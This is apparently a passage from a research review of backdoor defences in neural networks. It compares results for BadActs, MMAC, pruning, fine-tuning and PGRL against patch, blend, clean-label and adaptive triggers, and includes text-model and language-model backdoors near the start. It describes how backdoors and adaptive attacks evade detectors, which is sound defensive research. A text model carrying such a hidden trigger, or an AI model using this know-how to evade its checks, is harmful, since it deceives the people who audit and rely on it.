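Yi and colleagues report that BadActs, which confines each neuron of a text model to an interval, also resists attackers who train the model to keep its activations near normal. BadActs has an advantage over a cap alone because it counts the neurons that fall outside their intervals. Spreading the backdoor over more neurons raises that count unless each of them stays within its interval.

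BadActs's detection results for ordinary attacks suggest that a trigger spread through the text is only somewhat harder to catch. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, it averaged 97.5 for rare words, 97.8 for a fixed sentence, 96.1 for biblical style and 91.8 for sentence structure. The lowest score was 85.4, for sentence structure on HSOL. A style or structure can affect most of the words in a text, so this kind of detection can work without a clean majority of words. The trigger still has to push the model's neurons outside their normal range.

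Wang and colleagues likewise report that MMAC is robust to attackers with full knowledge of it. Yet the chessboard trigger, which was not designed to defeat MMAC, sometimes still works after MMAC is applied, and it lowers clean accuracy almost not at all. Their extension, MMDF, compares margins with and without the cap. It can detect the chessboard trigger because many slight changes in activation can add up to a large change in the margin.

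## Surveys and large comparisons of defences

Large comparisons test many defences against the same attacks. They group defences by when they act and what they inspect, but don't record which ones work only if backdoor features are few. Evidence about whether relying on a clean majority is a common weakness therefore has to come from patterns in the results.

### How researchers usually test defences

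Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 defences. They collected 181 papers from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025, and added Fine-Pruning and STRIP because later papers often use them for comparison. For each paper, they recorded the attacks, datasets, network designs, poison fractions, and what the defender needs to know.

Researchers tested more than 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% on ImageNet. BadNets and Blend were the most common attacks, and none of the five most common attacks was newer than 2021. Clean-label attacks were rare. Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that researchers "almost never" test defences against attackers who know how the defences work. By their own count, however, researchers considered such an attacker for about 58% of defences, though this figure doesn't measure how strong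 the tests were.

The usual tests include a trigger that leaves no majority of untouched pixels, since Blend can cover a whole picture. The lack of clean-label attacks is a bigger gap. In the language models that Zeng and colleagues studied, clean-label backdoors relied more on directions that were also active in normal use. Only 9 of the 183 papers measured how well an attack was hidden, either in the picture or inside the network, so most give little idea of how widely their backdoors spread.

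### Sixteen defences on three datasets

Abad and colleagues also tested 16 of the defences against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with four network designs and poison fractions from 0.5% to 20%. They ran more than 3,000 experiments and kept each defence at its default settings.

The attacks differed greatly in strength even without a defence. For ResNet-18, the average success rates were:

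| Attack | Trigger | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch | 97.41% | 79.66% |
| Blend | Translucent image | 51.24% | 84.67% |
| WaNet | Warping | 47.87% | 49.01% |
| AdvDoor | One perturbation, calculated to mislead the network on any picture | 99.22% | 0.02% |
| Narcissus | Clean-label perturbation | 83.96% | 0.72% |

An attack success rate of 40% after a defence would therefore be a large improvement for BadNets on CIFAR-100, but only a small one for Blend. AdvDoor and Narcissus didn't work on ImageNet at all, so that dataset can't be used to test defences against them.

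On CIFAR-100, two defences, NAD and PDB, reduced the success rates of patch and additive triggers to 1% or less, with a clean accuracy of 60% to 70%. PDB plants a defensive backdoor of its own. Both defences worked even against Blend, an additive trigger that covers the whole picture.

Narcissus was harder to stop. Two defences suppressed it only by reducing clean accuracy to single digits. Trap and Replace did better, with an attack success rate of about 22% and a clean accuracy of about 53%. It is designed to confine the backdoor to a small part of the network, which the defender then replaces, so it does not assume that the backdoor is already narrow.

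The detection results also suggest that how much of the image a trigger covers isn't the main problem. Neural Cleanse, BAN and Unicorn (another method that reconstructs triggers) generally detected successful BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors but missed successful Narcissus ones. Perturbations like AdvDoor's usually cover the whole image. If AdvDoor's did too, the failures on Narcissus are more likely due to its clean labels than to the number of pixels its trigger changes.

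The dataset often mattered more than the trigger. Metasift, which picks out a clean subset of the training data, was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet. It kept clean accuracy at about 71% and reduced the success rates of BadNets, Blend and WaNet to 0.7% or less, but on CIFAR-100 it left a clean accuracy of only 9% to 13%. NAD had a clean accuracy of 62% to 68% on CIFAR-100 and 0.1% on ImageNet.

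Abad and colleagues acknowledge that using default settings probably makes several defences look less effective than they are. They also repeated one BadNets experiment ten times, and the attack success rate varied widely between runs for more than half of the defences. A difference between two triggers in a single run may therefore be due to chance.

### Small patches and triggers that cover the picture

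*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) compared 16 methods for removing a backdoor from a trained network. The comparison covered eight attacks, three datasets (CIFAR-10, traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet), four network designs, and poison fractions of 1%, 5% and 10%, giving 288 attack scenarios. The defender had 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class. With ten random selections of clean images for each setting, there were 122,236 experiments in total.

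Two of the eight attacks, BadNets and IAB, use local triggers, which change a small part of the picture. The other six use global triggers. Dunnett and colleagues report results for each attack but don't compare the two groups directly. Blend and SSBA, which adds a different faint pattern to each picture, were the hardest to remove, and both are global. But global triggers weren't consistently harder to remove than local ones. Zheng and colleagues' divergence test worked well against Bpp, which is global, but did worse against Blend than any other leading method. For most methods, results against the BadNets patch also varied widely.

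Dunnett and colleagues classify Blend, LF and Signal identically. All three attacks add a fixed pattern across the whole image, and the attacker only needs to poison the training data. Blend was still harder to remove than the other two, so removal must also depend on something outside this classification, such as the strength of the pattern or the features it resembles.

The only grouping they compare is fixed triggers against triggers that vary from picture to picture. Most defences did better against the varying triggers. However, three of the four attacks with varying triggers (IAB, Bpp and WaNet) also require the attacker to control training, while none of the attacks with fixed triggers do. The fourth, SSBA, needs only poisoned data, and it was among the hardest to remove. Control over training may therefore explain the difference better than variation in the trigger does.

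The poison fraction, which doesn't measure the number of backdoor features, had little effect on most methods.

### Pruning, caps and recovery

The comparison is more informative about methods that look for outlying features. None of the newer pruning methods improved on the median results of Fine-Pruning. Two methods from Zheng and colleagues, channel-sensitivity pruning and the divergence test, had low median attack success rates but failed badly in a substantial minority of settings. The activation cap from *MM-BD*, a forerunner of MMAC, had a high median attack success rate.

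Two fine-tuning methods, FT-SAM and SAU, removed backdoors more reliably. FT-SAM trains the network to stay accurate when its weights change slightly, and SAU trains it on images altered slightly to mislead it. Neither has to identify a small set of backdoor channels, though both reduce clean accuracy more than ordinary fine-tuning does.

One would expect this if many, but not all, backdoors depend on a few channels that stand out. It is weak evidence, though, because how well the pruning methods work also depends on the network design. For example, pruning by sensitivity lost much more clean accuracy on EfficientNet than on the other designs.

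Dunnett and colleagues also point out that in Zheng and colleagues' original measurements, most channels reacted to the trigger at least slightly. Backdoor features were therefore a majority if any reaction counts, but a minority if only a strong reaction does. The channels didn't form two distinct groups, so the data don't provide a natural place to draw the line.

A low attack success rate also doesn't mean that the network classifies triggered pictures correctly. In the simple additive model, removing the backdoor's contribution should restore the right answer, because the clean features still favour it. But in the experiments, the network often misclassified more triggered pictures than its attack success rate and loss of clean accuracy would suggest. The trigger may hide or suppress clean evidence, or the repair may damage features that these pictures need. Either would be a problem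 even if clean features were in the majority.

The comparison also partly tests the pixel version of the assumption. Methods that reconstruct a trigger have to limit its size. Some limit the sum of the changes, which favours changing few pixels, while others limit the sum of the squared changes, which allows a faint pattern over many. Dunnett and colleagues found that the first limit had no clear advantage against small patches, and that the second didn't ensure success against Blend or SSBA. But they list only one of the methods they tested, Neural Cleanse, as using the first limit, and they ran it only on CIFAR-10.

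### Defences that rest on other assumptions

Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (a different group from the developers of AEVA), tested eight defences that try to train a clean network on poisoned data. These defences don't rest on a count of backdoor features:

- ABL, PIPD, ASD and CBD assume that a network learns poisoned examples before clean ones.
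- VaB makes the same assumption and also uses semi-supervised learning, which learns partly from pictures without labels.
- DBD first learns features without labels, so that the network can't link the trigger to a false label.
- EBD assumes that changes such as cropping or rotating a picture disturb triggers more than natural features.
- CT trains on deliberately mislabelled clean pictures to disrupt the ordinary task. Pictures whose predictions still don't change are suspect.

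The tests used CIFAR-10 and three attacks. The first is a 6-by-6 patch, which covers 3.5% of the picture. The second is Adap-Blend, which includes cover pictures that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The third is Freq, a clean-label attack with a high-frequency pattern. The table shows the share of poisoned pictures that each defence flagged at poison fractions of 5% and 0.3%, and the range for clean pictures flagged by mistake. It omits CBD, which doesn't flag pictures, and includes the new method, PGRL.

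| Defence | Patch, 5% / 0.3% | Adap-Blend, 5% / 0.3% | Freq, 5% / 0.3% | Clean pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 95% / 2% | 0% / 0% | 93% / 1% | 1–5% |
| PIPD | 95% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 91% / 0% | 0–2% |
| ASD | 100% / 12% | 39% / 33% | 91% / 62% | 47–51% |
| VaB | 100% / 65% | 5% / 8% | 100% / 100% | 19–48% |
| DBD | 99% / 100% | 97% / 100% | 30% / 64% | 47–51% |
| EBD | 100% / 100% | 29% / 21% | 30% / 91% | 7–80% |
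| CT | 100% / 100% | 91% / 64% | 100% / 73% | 23–69% |
| PGRL | 99% / 100% | 96% / 86% | 93% / 93% | 2–3% |

Each of the eight existing defences failed against at least one attack, though CT failed only when clean data was scarce. With 2,000 clean pictures, CT found nearly all the poisoned examples in every attack. With 100, the number used in the table, it flagged many clean pictures too, and the resulting networks had clean accuracy below 88%.

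Trigger size doesn't explain these failures. At 5% poison, ABL found almost as many poisoned pictures for Freq as for the patch. It failed on the same patch at 0.3% poison, when the network no longer learned the poisoned pictures first. Adap-Blend also defeated ABL, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the cover pictures. The network learns to ignore the trigger from these pictures and to follow it from the poisoned ones, so it learns the backdoor more slowly.

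They support this explanation by testing one half of PGRL on the patch, with and without cover pictures. This half trains only on pictures whose labels match the nearest class in the network's internal features, where each class's position is the average of ten known clean pictures, called a prototype. It produced a backdoored network without cover pictures and a clean one with them. The trigger was the same size in both cases, so its size can't explain the difference.

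The other half of PGRL measures how far each training picture's internal features lie from those of clean pictures, and trains the network to unlearn the distant ones. On its own, this half found only 7% of the poisoned pictures for Adap-Blend at 0.3%. Together, the two halves kept the attack success rate below 2% and clean accuracy above 91% in all six tests. PGRL also reduced the success rate of WaNet from 65% to 2% and that of COMBAT, a clean-label attack, from 92% to 0%. COMBAT worked only after Guo and colleagues made its trigger much stronger than in the original attack.

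PGRL therefore did well against a wide range of attacks without counting backdoor features, but it still assumes that poisoned pictures have labels that don't fit them or unusual internal features. In an adaptive test, a trigger designed to avoid both succeeded 66% of the time. It succeeded 64% of the time when none of the training data was poisoned, so it worked mostly by exploiting features that the network learns without poisoning.

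### Trigger size as a stand-in for feature count

Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) trained 11,120 backdoored networks for an earlier review, also titled *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"). They tested three attacks at four poison fractions, and for BadNets they also varied the patch's size, position and colour. They concluded that trigger size influences an attack more than the poison fraction does.

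This fits the theory of Seddik and Seddik, in which a backdoor's effect is proportional to πα⁴ when the model can learn new features. If the change to each pixel stays the same, doubling the number of trigger pixels multiplies α by √2 and the effect by four, while doubling the poison fraction π only doubles the effect. However, the experiments adapted networks already trained on other data, which may limit how many new features they learn. The result also depends on the range of sizes and poison fractions tested.

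Bigger patches help the attacker, but they can still leave most pixels unchanged. Among the earlier patch attacks for which Abad and colleagues list a size, triggers ranged from a single pixel to 25% of the picture. Neural Cleanse missed the largest patch in the NeuronInspect tests, which also left most pixels unchanged.

The number of pixels a trigger changes is also a poor guide to how many internal features the backdoor uses. The Blend backdoor that Zheng and colleagues pruned had a global trigger but depended on relatively few channels, and a small patch could affect many. A defence's failure against a global trigger therefore doesn't show that the backdoor used many internal features.

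Comparing attacks doesn't isolate the effect of the number of pixels changed either. BadNets and Blend are about as similar as two standard attacks get, since both use a fixed trigger and need only poisoned training data. But BadNets replaces a few pixels completely, while Blend changes many pixels slightly and leaves the original picture visible. A difference in results could come from the number of pixels changed, the strength of each change or the amount of clean evidence that remains.

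None of these four studies directly varies the number of internal backdoor features. To do so, researchers would have to train backdoors that use a set number of channels while keeping the trigger, labels, poison fraction and undefended success rate the same. They could then run each defence on networks that differ mainly in how many channels carry the backdoor.
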